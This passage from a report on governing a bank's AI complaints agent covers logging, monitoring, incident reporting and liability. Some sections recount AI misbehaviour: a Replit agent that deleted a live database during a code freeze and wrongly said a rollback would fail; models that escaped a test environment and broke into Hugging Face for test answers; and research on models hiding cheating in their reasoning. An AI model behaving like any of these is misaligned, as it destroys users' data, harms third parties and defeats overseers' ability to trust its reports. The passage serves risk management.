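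Newer proposals try to cover more than identity. AITLP, a draft submitted to the IETF, would give each agent a defined mandate and a managed life cycle, and let its organisation revoke its authority. Another IETF draft separates identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust, on the grounds that people currently confuse them. Anyone can submit such a draft, and neither is an agreed standard, so the bank should not make a contract depend on them.

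Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose an independent legal registry to establish both. A contract between a bank and its vendor can establish much of this if it names the agent by the same identifier that appears in the token, states what the agent may do, and specifies who at the bank can change that.

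## Recording and checking what the agent does

Spending limits and approvals prevent some wrong refunds. To find the others, the bank needs a record of each case that lets someone who was not involved work out what the agent did, what information it had and on whose authority it acted. Agent software rarely produces such a record by default. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, no framework kept enough evidence about an individual decision to explain it to the customer, so the team had to build the record-keeping itself.

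### The record for one case

Complaint 48213 ended with a refund of €120 for a duplicate card payment. A complete record of it would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The complaint and the message that opened the session | Bank |
| Person responsible | Duty manager 17 | Bank |
| Agent version | Configuration 12, with its standing instructions and tools | Provider, with an approved copy at the bank |
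| Model version | The model that ran | Provider |
| Material read | Complaint text, two debits of €120, refund policy version 7 | Bank for what it sent, provider for what reached the model |
| Tool calls | Three, each with a number, arguments and result | Bank for calls that arrived, provider for calls the agent attempted |
| Approval | None needed, since the refund was within €500 | Bank |
| Credential | The token's identifier | Bank |
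| Times | Start and end of each call, in UTC | Both |
| Model's output | Closing note and any written reasoning | Provider |
| Result | €120 refunded, letter sent | Bank |

The bank should log the token's identifier but never the token itself, because anyone who read the log could then use it.

Only the provider can confirm which model ran. The bank may have pinned a version, but nothing in its own systems shows that the provider used it. The provider also has the only record of the exact text the model received, which may differ from what the bank sent. In a long session, for example, the agent's software may replace earlier messages with a summary. The event that marks such a summary contains only an identifier and a time, according to *List Events*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. From that event, a reviewer can tell that the model worked from a shortened history, but not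 what the summary left out.

Every log entry also needs the case number. Guda and colleagues fixed their untraceable tool logs by requiring each call to include the number. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the chain of calls for any case from its number alone. The team had to change every tool to accept the number, so requiring it before anyone builds the tools takes less work.

### Why the bank needs its own log

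The provider's record covers only what passes through its software. If a thief copies the agent's credential and uses it from another computer, the thief's requests appear only in the bank's systems.

Guda and colleagues prove that their software can determine from the log alone whether a case followed the rules, but only if every tool call passes through the checkpoint that writes the log. A call that takes another route leaves no entry, and nothing in the log shows that one is missing. The bank's gateway is the natural checkpoint because the bank can make it the only way for the agent to reach the complaints and refund systems.

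The provider's record may also be unreliable in a dispute. Whoever holds the account with the hosting service can delete sessions, and the provider may be liable for an error that the record would prove. Forough and colleagues add that someone who has taken over the provider's cloud systems could silently change a tool's result on its way to the agent. The agent might then refund a payment that the bank's records never contained. The bank could prove that the result was changed only if it had kept a copy of what it sent.

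The gateway should write one entry before it passes on a request and another when the response comes back. If something crashes in between, the log will contain a call that started but never finished, which is easy to find. If the gateway can't write the first entry, it should refuse the refund. Guda and colleagues apply a similar rule at the end of a case, where the software sends the case to a person instead of finalizing the decision if the evidence is incomplete.

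### What hosted services export, keep and withhold

Anthropic's event log for a session records the conversation, tool calls, approvals, errors, instructions added partway through and changes to the session's settings. It does not include the model's reasoning, so a bank that archives only the log will not have that reasoning. The log's "thinking" event is only "a progress signal, not a content carrier". The reasoning does appear in a viewer on Anthropic's website, which only developers and administrators can open, according to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*.

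Once OpenAI has enabled export for a customer's organisation, the customer can download "traces", which can contain the agent's instructions, the model's inputs and outputs, and each tool call's arguments and result. OpenAI's *Tracing* qualifies several of these with "when recorded" or "when available", and does not list the text of the model's reasoning. Traces become available only after a turn, or cycle of work, has ended, and a download includes only those that are ready, so a bank that downloads the day's traces at midnight may miss the last few cases. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* says the service does not report whether it has cut short a command's output, so a result that looks complete may not be.

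By default, AWS supplies only metrics, such as counts and durations, for agents and gateways, so a bank has to arrange for more detailed records. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a single file containing every step of an interaction, including model calls and actions. Salesforce, OpenAI and Anthropic all support OpenTelemetry, a common format for such records, although Anthropic's export is also in beta. A bank with agents from several providers can use the format to collect their records in one place.

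Retention is easier to compare. The table draws on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's equivalent page.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Routine safety copies | 30 days for its most capable models | 30 days by default |
| Longer retention | Up to two years for flagged content, or as the law requires | Where the law or protection from harm requires it |
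| Option to store nothing | Only for self-hosted agents | Not for agents |

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree publicly about keeping copies of customer data for safety checks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI previewed a way to run safety checks for business customers without retaining their data, while Anthropic considered logs essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. This disagreement should matter little to a bank choosing a hosted agent, because OpenAI's agent service is not eligible for zero retention.

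A bank that has bought a finished agent can't fetch these records itself. Its contract should require the vendor to deliver the full record of each session within a day, in a format the bank can read without the vendor's software.

### Tampering and clocks

A bank that relies on a log as evidence must be able to show that nobody has changed it. One method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry and the fingerprint before it:

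```
fingerprint(n) = hash( fingerprint(n-1) + entry(n) )
```

Anyone who altered entry 500 would have to recalculate every fingerprint after it. An administrator with full control of the log could do that, so the bank should copy the latest fingerprint every hour to storage that the administrator can't change. The bank can then detect any change to entries logged before the last copy. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it, and it won't reveal a call that the gateway never logged. If the calls in each case are numbered, as Guda and colleagues do, a lost entry shows up as a missing number.

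European Commission Regulation 2024/1774, which supplements DORA, requires banks to protect logs from tampering and deletion and to synchronise their systems' clocks with a reliable, documented source. It doesn't require the provider's clock to match the bank's, so the contract should. If the provider's clock runs five seconds fast, the combined record could show the bank paying a refund before the agent requested it.

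If the bank includes its own time in every response, the provider's record will contain both times and the bank can measure the difference. But it should not rely on times alone to order events. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, a customer's question and the agent's reply have the same timestamp, to the second. A call number that appears in both logs is more dependable.

### Keeping records long enough, but not too long

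The bank may need a case record long after the case has closed. Under the second Payment Services Directive, customers generally have up to 13 months after a debit to report an unauthorised payment, and a dispute over the bank's handling of the report could come even later. Guda and colleagues note that the AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The complaints agent isn't high-risk, and six months would be too short for it anyway.

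A bank's privacy team might reasonably want the provider to delete customer data after 30 days. For the complaints agent, that could destroy the only record of the model's output before most disputes begin. But if nobody deletes anything, about 730,000 transcripts a year will accumulate on computers the bank doesn't administer. Anthropic lets business customers set retention periods for ordinary chats, but these don't apply to its hosted agents, so those sessions remain until somebody deletes them.

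The bank can resolve the conflict by copying each session to its own archive when the case closes, checking that the copy is complete, and then having the provider delete its copy. The contract should set a deadline for the deletion and require written confirmation. At OpenAI, for instance, the customer loses access to a deleted session, but physical deletion may continue afterwards. The provider's backups may also last longer, so the bank should mention them in its privacy documents.

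Data-protection law, rather than storage cost, limits how much the bank can keep. If each case takes 100 kilobytes, a year of cases takes 73 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone, but the law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The bank might keep full transcripts for three years, adjusted for the time limits on legal claims in its country, and after that only the decision, the amount and the fingerprints. A customer can ask the bank to erase personal data, but the bank may keep what it needs to meet a legal duty or defend a claim.

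### Reconciling 6,000 calls with 6,012

Suppose the provider reports 6,000 tool calls for one day, but the bank's systems record 6,012 under the agent's identity. The difference has many possible explanations, most of them harmless.

| Possible cause | How the bank can recognise it |
|---|---|
| The connection failed and the provider's software sent the request again | The same call number twice, usually seconds apart |
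| The two companies assign calls to different days | A matching entry in the provider's log for the day before or after |
| The provider's export was incomplete | Missing call numbers, which appear in a later export |
| A long list of payments arrived in several pages | One call number with consecutive page numbers |
| The agent ran a script that contacted the bank repeatedly | One command in the provider's log, a burst of requests in the bank's |
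| The provider's software checked the connection | A request that neither reads a record nor pays a refund |
| The provider's staff ran a test with the live credential | A session that belongs to no complaint, which the provider can explain |
| Another agent or a thief used the identity | No matching session or open complaint, perhaps an unfamiliar network address |

The bank should match the calls one by one, because there can be more than 12 mismatches even when the totals differ by only 12. If 5,997 calls appear in both logs, another 15 appear only in the bank's log and three only in the provider's.

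The provider counts all of a session's calls on the day the session began, while the bank counts each call on the day it arrived. A session that opened just before the first midnight accounts for three of the bank's 15 unmatched calls, and another that opened just before the second midnight accounts for all three of the provider's, so these differences cancel out in the totals. If the two companies had used different time zones, each hour of difference would have left about 250 calls unmatched at each end of the day.

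Of the remaining 12 calls, nine are retries. Anthropic's event log can help confirm this because it records when a session hits an error and restarts automatically. The bank should check that no retry led to a second payment, which the unique key on each refund should have prevented. An engineer at the provider made another two calls while investigating a fault. They did no damage, but the engineer should have used the test account, and the bank should ask how a provider employee could use the live credential.

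The last call, which has no match in the provider's log, read the payment record of a customer who had not complained. The agent may have read the wrong record while the provider's logging failed, or somebody else may have the credential. Until the bank knows which, it should treat the call as a possible theft and revoke the credential. This one call among 6,012 is the best reason to match the logs every day. Matching would be worth doing even if both logs showed 6,000 calls, because a missing call and one made with a stolen credential would cancel out in the totals.

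The bank can automate nearly all of this. It should match refunds more often than reads, perhaps every hour, and compare amounts as well as the number of calls. A refund of €450 that the provider recorded as €45 would pass a check that only counted calls.

### Reasoning is a clue, not proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. For the duplicate payment, the agent might write that the two debits have the same amount and merchant, and that the refund policy therefore applies. This reasoning helps a reviewer find the step where a case went wrong. It can also show that the agent was manipulated, for example if it mentions following an instruction in the complaint.

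In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating by a model that was learning to write software. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the model hard to keep signs of cheating out of its reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. A vendor that trains its agent to produce reassuring explanations could make those explanations less informative in the same way.

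Reasoning can also be misleading without any such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a bank can't tell from a single explanation whether the model has left something out.

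The agent might refuse a claim because the customer writes badly, but cite the payment date as its reason. To test this, the bank can rewrite the complaint in good prose without changing the facts, then run each version ten times in the test environment. If the agent pays the claim much more often with the polished version, the writing probably influenced its decision, even if its stated reasoning doesn't mention it. When the bank explains a refusal to a customer, it should rely on the written policy and facts it can check in its own records, not on the model's explanation of its decision.

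### Turning logs into monitoring

Some log entries should alert an employee immediately, such as a read that matches no open complaint or a refund request that the gateway blocked. A case with more than ten calls instead of the usual three is also worth checking.

Other problems show up only in totals. Suppose 40% of complaints normally end in a refund. At 83 complaints an hour, the bank would expect about 33 refunds, with a standard deviation of √(83 × 0.4 × 0.6), or roughly 4.5. It could set an alert for any hour with fewer than 20 refunds or more than 46, which is about three standard deviations either way. If complaints arrived steadily, chance alone would trigger the alert about twice a month. If the agent misread a refund rule at six in the evening and started refunding 60% of complaints, refunds would rise to about 50 an hour, and the alert would probably go off by seven. Real complaints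 arrive less steadily, so the bank should set separate ranges for nights, weekends and paydays.

The same alert would miss a fault that changed the outcome of one complaint in a hundred, because the hourly figure would barely move. For simple rules, the bank can check every case with ordinary software. A program can confirm that each refund for a duplicate payment has two matching debits, and that no claim with two matching debits was refused. Guda and colleagues propose a similar comparison between the factors behind a decision and those the policy calls for. They point out that it catches a manipulated agent only if the manipulation makes the result depart from the policy.

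The bank also needs to measure what happens to customers afterwards. It can track how many complain again within 30 days and how often an employee or ombudsman overturns the agent's refusals. These measures are slow and miss customers who give up, but they may reveal wrong refusals, which the spending caps can't catch.

Finally, people should review a random sample of cases. As in the tests before launch, finding no errors in 300 cases is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or 20 wrong cases a day. This 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which the chance of finding no errors, (1 − p)³⁰⁰, equals 5%. If the reviewers find one error, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or 32 wrong cases a day.

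Both figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they miss a fifth of the errors, a clean sample of 300 provides as much evidence as 240 perfect reviews, and the bound rises from 20 cases a day to 25. The bank can estimate the share of errors reviewers miss by adding cases it knows are wrong to the sample, as it does for approvals. Like the employees who approve refunds, reviewers should work from the complaint and the bank's payment records, not from the agent's closing note.

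At 15 minutes per case, 300 reviews take 75 hours. The bank could spread them over a month by doing ten a day, seven days a week, which would take about half of one employee's time. To lower the bound to 0.1%, it would need 3,000 clean reviews a month, or about five employees. This is expensive, but the bank needed 100 people to settle the complaints by hand.

Ten random reviews a day are a poor way to catch a new fault quickly. A fault affecting 5% of cases would produce 100 wrong decisions a day, but the chance of finding at least one in that day's sample would be 40%. The bank should also review cases that are more likely to be wrong, such as refusals, refunds just below €500 and cases settled soon after a change to the agent. It should keep these cases out of its estimate of the overall error rate, because they would make the agent look worse than it is.

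### Treating new models and instructions as changes to the service

A sample of cases describes only the version of the agent that handled them. OSFI warns that updates to prompts, models, data sources, tools or third-party services can unintentionally change an AI system's behaviour, and recommends that companies apply their normal change controls to these updates. EFR similarly says that suppliers' updates may weaken controls at many firms at once.

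*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) measured the size of such effects by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of the same OpenAI models. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. In a test with a simple agent that answered questions by searching, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse. Those models are obsolete, but the formatting problem could still affect any agent, because the software around a model needs its output in a particular form.

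Outdated policy documents can also cause errors. Guda and colleagues' agents used an old policy and kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Internal auditors found the error. The team then required a person to approve each new version of a policy before the agents could use it, and recorded which version applied to each case. This delays new rules slightly, which the team accepted in exchange for more control.

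The bank should fix the versions of both the agent's configuration and the model behind it. OpenAI offers some models as dated snapshots, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, so a customer can specify one. Fixing a version works only until the provider retires it, so the contract also needs notice periods. The bank might ask for 60 days' notice of a new model and ten business days' notice of a change to instructions or tools. It should be able to test the new version throughout the notice period, and the old one should remain available for 90 days after the switch. For an urgent security patch, the vendor could give notice on the same day, and the bank could lower the refund limit until it has finished testing.

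Before accepting a change, the bank should run a regression test, which checks whether something that used to work has stopped working. It can give the old and new versions the same 3,000 closed complaints and study the cases where their answers differ. Suppose the old version gets 2,975 right and the new one 2,985. The new version makes fewer errors overall, but it may have corrected 25 old errors and introduced 15 new ones. At that rate, it would give ten customers a day a wrong answer where the old version would have been right. The bank can accept the update if the new errors are clumsy sentences in letters, but it should not if several are refusals to refund unauthorised payments.

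The bank should write its rule for refusing an update before anyone sees the results, while nobody is under pressure to approve it. It could refuse any version that attempts a forbidden payment, makes more errors overall than its predecessor, or makes a new kind of serious error that the vendor can't correct. It should also repeat the attack tests, since a model that settles ordinary complaints better may be easier to manipulate.

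Refusing the new version is also risky, because the old one may contain a known weakness or the vendor may be about to withdraw it. If the bank can't safely run either version, it can require an employee's approval for every case.

An update that passes should start with a small share of the work. If the new version handles 5% of complaints for a week, the bank will have 700 real cases to examine before it moves the rest. The bank can tell from its logs which version settled each complaint, provided the new version has its own identity.

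## When something goes wrong: containment, reporting and who bears the loss

A trial on 5% of complaints limits the harm from an update that the bank knows about. It doesn't help if the vendor changes the agent without notice, or if somebody breaks into the vendor's systems. The bank then has to stop the agent, report to its supervisor within hours and work out who pays for the damage, while much of the evidence is on the vendor's computers. It can prepare for most of this in the contract.

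### Three kinds of incident

The provider may fail or suffer a breach, as Salesloft did when an attacker stole its customers' tokens. The bank's logs may look normal at first because a stolen token is genuine. The first warning often comes from the provider.

An outsider may also misdirect the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a complaint. The agent then uses its own valid credential for the outsider's purposes, so the outsider doesn't need to break in.

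The agent may also do harm within its permissions, without any attacker. It might misread a refund rule and pay hundreds of claims it should have refused.

These incidents need different repairs. After a breach, the bank has to replace every credential the provider held, and it can't assume the provider's logs are accurate. After a misdirection, it has to find other complaints that contain the same text. After an error by the agent, the credentials are probably safe, but employees have to recheck every case that the faulty version settled. In the first hour, the bank will rarely know which has happened, so it should assume a breach until it has evidence of another cause.

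### Replit: harm within the agent's permissions

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software for its customers. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, so nobody was supposed to change the live system.

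The agent had access to the database, and the freeze was only an instruction, so no software blocked the deletion. This is why software should enforce the bank's refund limit.

Lemkin then asked whether he could get the data back. The agent replied that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a database, would not work. He later posted that "the rollback did work", according to LatestLY. The agent also apologised and said it had panicked, but a model can produce such an explanation whatever caused the error. A bank should follow recovery procedures it has tested, and never rely on the agent that caused the damage for recovery steps.

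Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had begun automatically separating test databases from live ones and was working on a planning-only mode for the agent. Both are the right kind of fix, because they don't depend on the agent following instructions. According to NDTV, Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. A refund of fees is a common remedy for a software fault, but it may be tiny compared with the damage.

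### Hugging Face: harm without any permission

A year later, agents broke into a company that had granted them no access. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know which model was behind the attack.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

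Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI for these agents, so it had no agreed contact, no right to OpenAI's logs and no delegated credential to cancel. It had to detect the intruder, replace its own compromised credentials and rebuild the affected machines before it knew whom to contact. Outsourcing rules would have helped it little, since it had outsourced nothing. The example bank can shut its agent out in minutes and demand an explanation from a company it pays, but only if it has arranged both in advance.

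In its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A bank investigating hidden instructions in complaints could be blocked in the same way, so it should have a suitable model ready on its own machines. This would also keep customers' data away from another outside company.

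### The first hours

Suppose the complaints agent starts issuing wrong refunds at 02:00 on a Tuesday. By 09:00 it has settled 583 cases and paid 200 claims that it should have refused, averaging €350 each and €70,000 in total. The wrong refunds raise the hourly total from the usual €5,000 to €15,000, which is below the hourly cap of €25,000. The total for the previous 24 hours is €190,000, just under the daily cap of €200,000. An alarm for unusual numbers of refunds goes off at about 03:00, but it sends an email to a mailbox that nobody reads at night, and an employee opens the email at 09:00.

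The bank should stop the agent before investigating. At 09:10 the duty manager closes the gateway without needing the vendor's help, so no request from the agent can reach the bank's systems. The vendor should then interrupt the sessions still running on its side without deleting them, because they contain evidence.

Next, the bank revokes the agent's tokens and the vendor's means of identifying itself to the gateway. Revocation comes second because tokens already issued may keep working until they expire. A bank that keeps credentials in the vendor's vault has no gateway to close, so it should block the agent's identity in the refund system and every other system that accepts its tokens.

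The third job is to preserve both sides' logs. The bank normally tells the vendor to delete each session once the bank has archived it, so the bank has to suspend those deletions. It also needs material it doesn't routinely copy, such as the history of changes to the agent, the log of access by the vendor's staff and the contents of any open workspace. The vendor has to pass the same request to the model developer and the cloud host. Each company should record fingerprints of the files it preserves, so that nobody can later claim another company altered them.

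The bank then reverses what refunds it can, first cancelling those that haven't left the bank. Recovering money that has reached a customer is harder, because some customers will already have spent it, and whether the bank may take a mistaken payment back out of an account depends on the account's terms and national law. A program can compare the refunds with the bank's payment records and produce a first list of errors by lunchtime. But the agent may also have refused valid claims, so employees should recheck all 583 cases. At 15 minutes each, that takes 146 hours, or about a day's work for 20 people.

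Finally, the bank informs the affected customers. When a major incident affects clients' financial interests, Article 19 of DORA requires the bank to tell them without undue delay about the incident and the measures it has taken. Customers whose valid claims the agent refused most need to be told, because they may otherwise give up. If customers received money by mistake, the bank should tell them before it tries to recover it.

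| Step | What the bank can do alone | What the contract must promise |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Close the gateway, switch off refunds | A contact who answers at any hour and interrupts sessions within 15 minutes |
| Revoke access | Cancel tokens and the vendor's access to the gateway | Confirmation that no copy of a credential is still in use |
| Preserve logs | Copy its own logs, suspend its deletion requests | A halt to deletion within an hour, including at nth parties |
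| Reverse the harm | Cancel pending refunds, reopen refused claims | A list of every case the faulty version handled |
| Inform customers | Write to them from its own records | Facts about any data exposed, and no public statement naming the bank without its consent |

DORA requires the bank's contract to oblige the provider to assist with an incident related to its service, either free of charge or at a price fixed in advance. For critical functions, the contract must also require the provider to report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver the agreed level of service. An agent that pays the wrong people might not trigger this reporting duty if the service is otherwise running normally. The contract should therefore define an incident to include wrong or unauthorised actions by the agent, even when they don't disrupt the service.

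### Deciding whether the incident is major

Under DORA, an EU bank must report "major" incidents to its supervisor. The regulation defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems, but Article 23 extends the reporting duties to payment-related incidents, whether or not they are ICT-related. A bank would therefore have to report a major payment-related incident caused by an agent misreading a rule, even if a lawyer could argue that the misreading did not compromise security.

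The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the test. The incident must have affected a critical service and crossed at least two of six thresholds. A successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the bank's systems that may lead to data losses is enough by itself. A thief who used the agent's token to read payment records would meet that condition. The wording fits less well for a fraudster who only sent a complaint with hidden instructions, because he never logged in to anything. The bank should still treat the case as malicious access, because the fraudster made the agent use its access for him.

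| Test | The bank's position at 13:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical service affected | The agent supports a critical function | Met |
| More than 10% of the service's daily transactions affected | 200 wrong refunds, against about 800 refunds on a normal day | Met |
| Downtime over two hours | The agent has been off since 09:10 | Met |
| Costs over €100,000 | The bank expects €150,000 | Met |
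| Reputation, including likely breaches of legal duties | Some refunds for unauthorised payments may be late | Possible |
| Impact in two or more member states | No foreign customers found yet | Not met |
| Data losses or malicious access | The vendor has not answered | Unknown |

Two of these results depend on interpretation. The 200 refunds exceed 10% only if the "service" is settling complaints, since they would be a negligible share of all the payments a large bank handles. The downtime resulted only from the bank stopping the agent, but the regulation measures downtime from when a service becomes unavailable to its users and makes no exception for a deliberate stop. A manager might hesitate to close the gateway if that makes the incident reportable. The bank should make clear in advance that nobody will be blamed for this, since a report costs far less than another €10,000 an hour in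 wrong refunds.

If two smaller incidents within six months have the same apparent root cause and would together be major, the bank must report them as one. It has to check for this every month. Two incidents that cost €60,000 each could together cross the cost threshold, so the bank has good reason to record minor agent errors by cause.

### The EU deadlines

The bank classifies the incident as major at 13:00. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires it to submit the first report within four hours of that decision and within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. The 24-hour limit would end at 09:00 on Wednesday, but the four-hour limit ends sooner, so the bank must report by 17:00.

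Slow classification can postpone the report beyond the 24-hour limit. If the bank classified the incident at 07:00 on Wednesday, the limit would leave it two hours to report instead of four. If it classified the incident at 10:00, after the 24 hours had passed, it would again have four hours. But the bank would have to tell its supervisor when it detected the incident, and the supervisor would probably ask about the delay. It might also ask whether the bank really became aware at 09:00, since its own alarm had gone off at about 03:00.

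The first report is short and describes the incident, how the bank discovered it, which criteria made it major and whether the bank has activated a continuity plan. The bank has to state the incident's origin only "where available", so it can file without hearing from the vendor.

The bank must file an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, even if nothing has changed. If it files the first at 17:00 on Tuesday, the intermediate report is due by 17:00 on Friday. This report covers when the incident occurred, its type, the techniques of any attacker, the systems affected, the impact on clients' finances and the steps towards recovery. The bank must update it when normal work resumes. The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report, and must give the root cause, the date the bank dealt with it, the costs and any money recovered.

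When a deadline falls on a weekend or public holiday, banks get no extra time for the first two reports, but they can submit the final report by noon on the next working day.

Under a separate deadline for personal data, the bank normally has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority after becoming aware that somebody has seen customers' data without permission. EU governments want to simplify these overlapping duties, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the position includes a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents. It isn't law yet, so the bank should plan around the existing deadlines.

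### When the provider answers after two days

At 09:30 on Tuesday, the bank asks the vendor what changed at 02:00. If the vendor answers 48 hours later, at 09:30 on Thursday, the bank will already have filed its first report without giving a cause. It will have 31.5 hours to check the explanation before the intermediate report is due, which is tight but workable.

Suppose the same incident begins on a Friday and the contract allows the vendor two business days to answer. The first report is due at 17:00 on Friday, and the intermediate report at 17:00 on Monday. The vendor's answer arrives at 09:30 on Tuesday, 16.5 hours too late. The bank has to report without knowing whether an attacker was involved, which is one of the things its supervisor will most want to know. Until the answer arrives, the bank also has to keep treating the incident as a possible breach, with the agent switched off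 and complaints arriving at 83 an hour.

The bank must file its report without waiting for the vendor. It should report what it can prove from its own logs, state what it has asked the vendor and when, and send an update once the vendor answers. If it can't meet a deadline, it has to tell the supervisor beforehand and explain why.

The final report is harder to finish on time, because the vendor or the model developer may be the only one who knows the root cause. If the bank updates its intermediate report on Tuesday, the one-month deadline restarts from that day, but the bank would still be late if the vendor took six weeks to investigate. The contract should set deadlines in hours or calendar days, not business days: a first answer within three hours, a written account of the known facts within 24 hours and a root-cause report within 20 calendar days. The first answer need only cover whether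 anything changed, whether there is any sign of an intruder and whether other customers have the same problem.

DORA lets a bank outsource incident reporting, but the bank remains fully responsible for it. The bank should not outsource it to the agent's vendor, which may have an interest in how the report describes the cause.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

Since 2022, US banking agencies have required banks to notify their main federal regulator of any computer-security incident that has materially disrupted their operations or is reasonably likely to. A bank must do this as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that such an incident has occurred. The rule sets no form for the notice and requires no follow-up reports.

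The rule also requires companies that provide certain services to banks to notify each affected bank as soon as possible once they determine that an incident has disrupted those services, or is likely to disrupt them, for four hours or more. This duty applies even if the contract doesn't mention it.

The wrong refunds would probably trigger neither duty. A loss of $70,000 doesn't materially disrupt a large bank, and the agent ran at full speed all night. The rule is aimed at attacks and outages, not at harm an agent does within its permissions. US banks should add a duty that applies to such harm to their contracts.

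The UK's regulators have been preparing a regime closer to the EU's. Under their December 2024 proposals, a firm would send a first report, normally within 24 hours, once an incident crosses thresholds concerning harm to consumers, the firm's safety and soundness, or the stability or integrity of the market. Updates and a final report would follow. The final rules may differ, so a firm with UK business should take its deadlines from them.

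| Rule | Clock starts when | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | The bank classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first, then one month after the latest intermediate report |
| EU data protection | The bank becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Missing details as they become known |
| US rule for banks | The bank determines that a notifiable incident has occurred | 36 hours | None |
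| US rule for providers | The provider determines that it has a disruption of at least four hours, or a likely one | As soon as possible, to the bank | None |
| UK proposals of 2024 | The incident crosses a threshold | Normally 24 hours | Updates, then a final report within 30 working days of resolution |

### Four kinds of responsibility

The bank answers to its supervisor for the whole incident, because under Article 28 of DORA it remains "fully responsible" for its legal obligations even when it uses outside ICT services.

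The bank also answers to its end customers. A customer with a valid claim for an unauthorised payment can demand the refund from the bank, whatever the vendor's software did. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia similarly ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Its decision doesn't bind European courts, but they would probably reject that argument too.

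Customers may sometimes also have a claim against the software's producer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that a new EU product liability directive will make it easier from December to seek compensation for harm from defective AI software. This will change little for the complaints agent, because the directive covers individuals' injuries, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as a refused refund. The bank can't use it to recover its own costs either.

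The contract determines whether the bank or the vendor pays for a loss. DORA requires the contract to allocate rights and obligations clearly, but sets no minimum for the compensation a vendor must offer.

Individual managers can be responsible too. DORA makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for ICT risk, and national authorities may be able to penalise its members. The UK goes further by assigning areas of a bank to named senior managers, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. In 2023, a UK regulator fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over a failed move to a new IT system. It found that he had not done enough to check whether the main supplier was ready. For the complaints agent, a regulator might ask the responsible manager why an alarm about refunds went to an unattended mailbox, and saying that the vendor changed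 the instructions would not answer that question.

### Dividing a loss of €150,000

Standard terms for cloud and AI services usually favour the provider. In 2025, the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS generally capped liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, excluded indirect losses such as lost profits, and included few promises about whether a model's output would be correct. Their indemnities (promises to cover claims by outsiders) mainly concerned intellectual property. An intellectual property indemnity would help if somebody claimed that the agent's letters infringed a copyright, but not if the agent paid the wrong person. Providers revise these terms often, so the bank has to read the version attached to its own contract.

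The incident costs the bank €150,000 before any recoveries. Besides the €70,000 in wrong refunds, the bank pays €35,000 for overtime, €30,000 for investigators and lawyers, and €15,000 for letters and compensation to customers. The investigators find that the vendor edited the agent's instructions at 02:00 without telling anyone. The vendor charges €0.50 per case, or €365,000 a year.

The standard terms cap the vendor's liability at €365,000, which is more than the entire loss. But the vendor may not have breached the contract at all, because it hasn't promised correct refunds or notice of changes. It offers only to return its fees for the 583 cases, about €290.

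Under negotiated terms, the vendor must give ten business days' notice of changes and pay for any wrong refunds that result from failing to do so. The bank must pay for any refunds issued more than 30 minutes after its own alarm goes off, because it could have stopped them. The two companies share the other costs equally.

| Cost | Amount | Vendor pays, standard terms | Vendor pays, negotiated terms | Bank pays, negotiated terms |
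|---|---|---|---|---|
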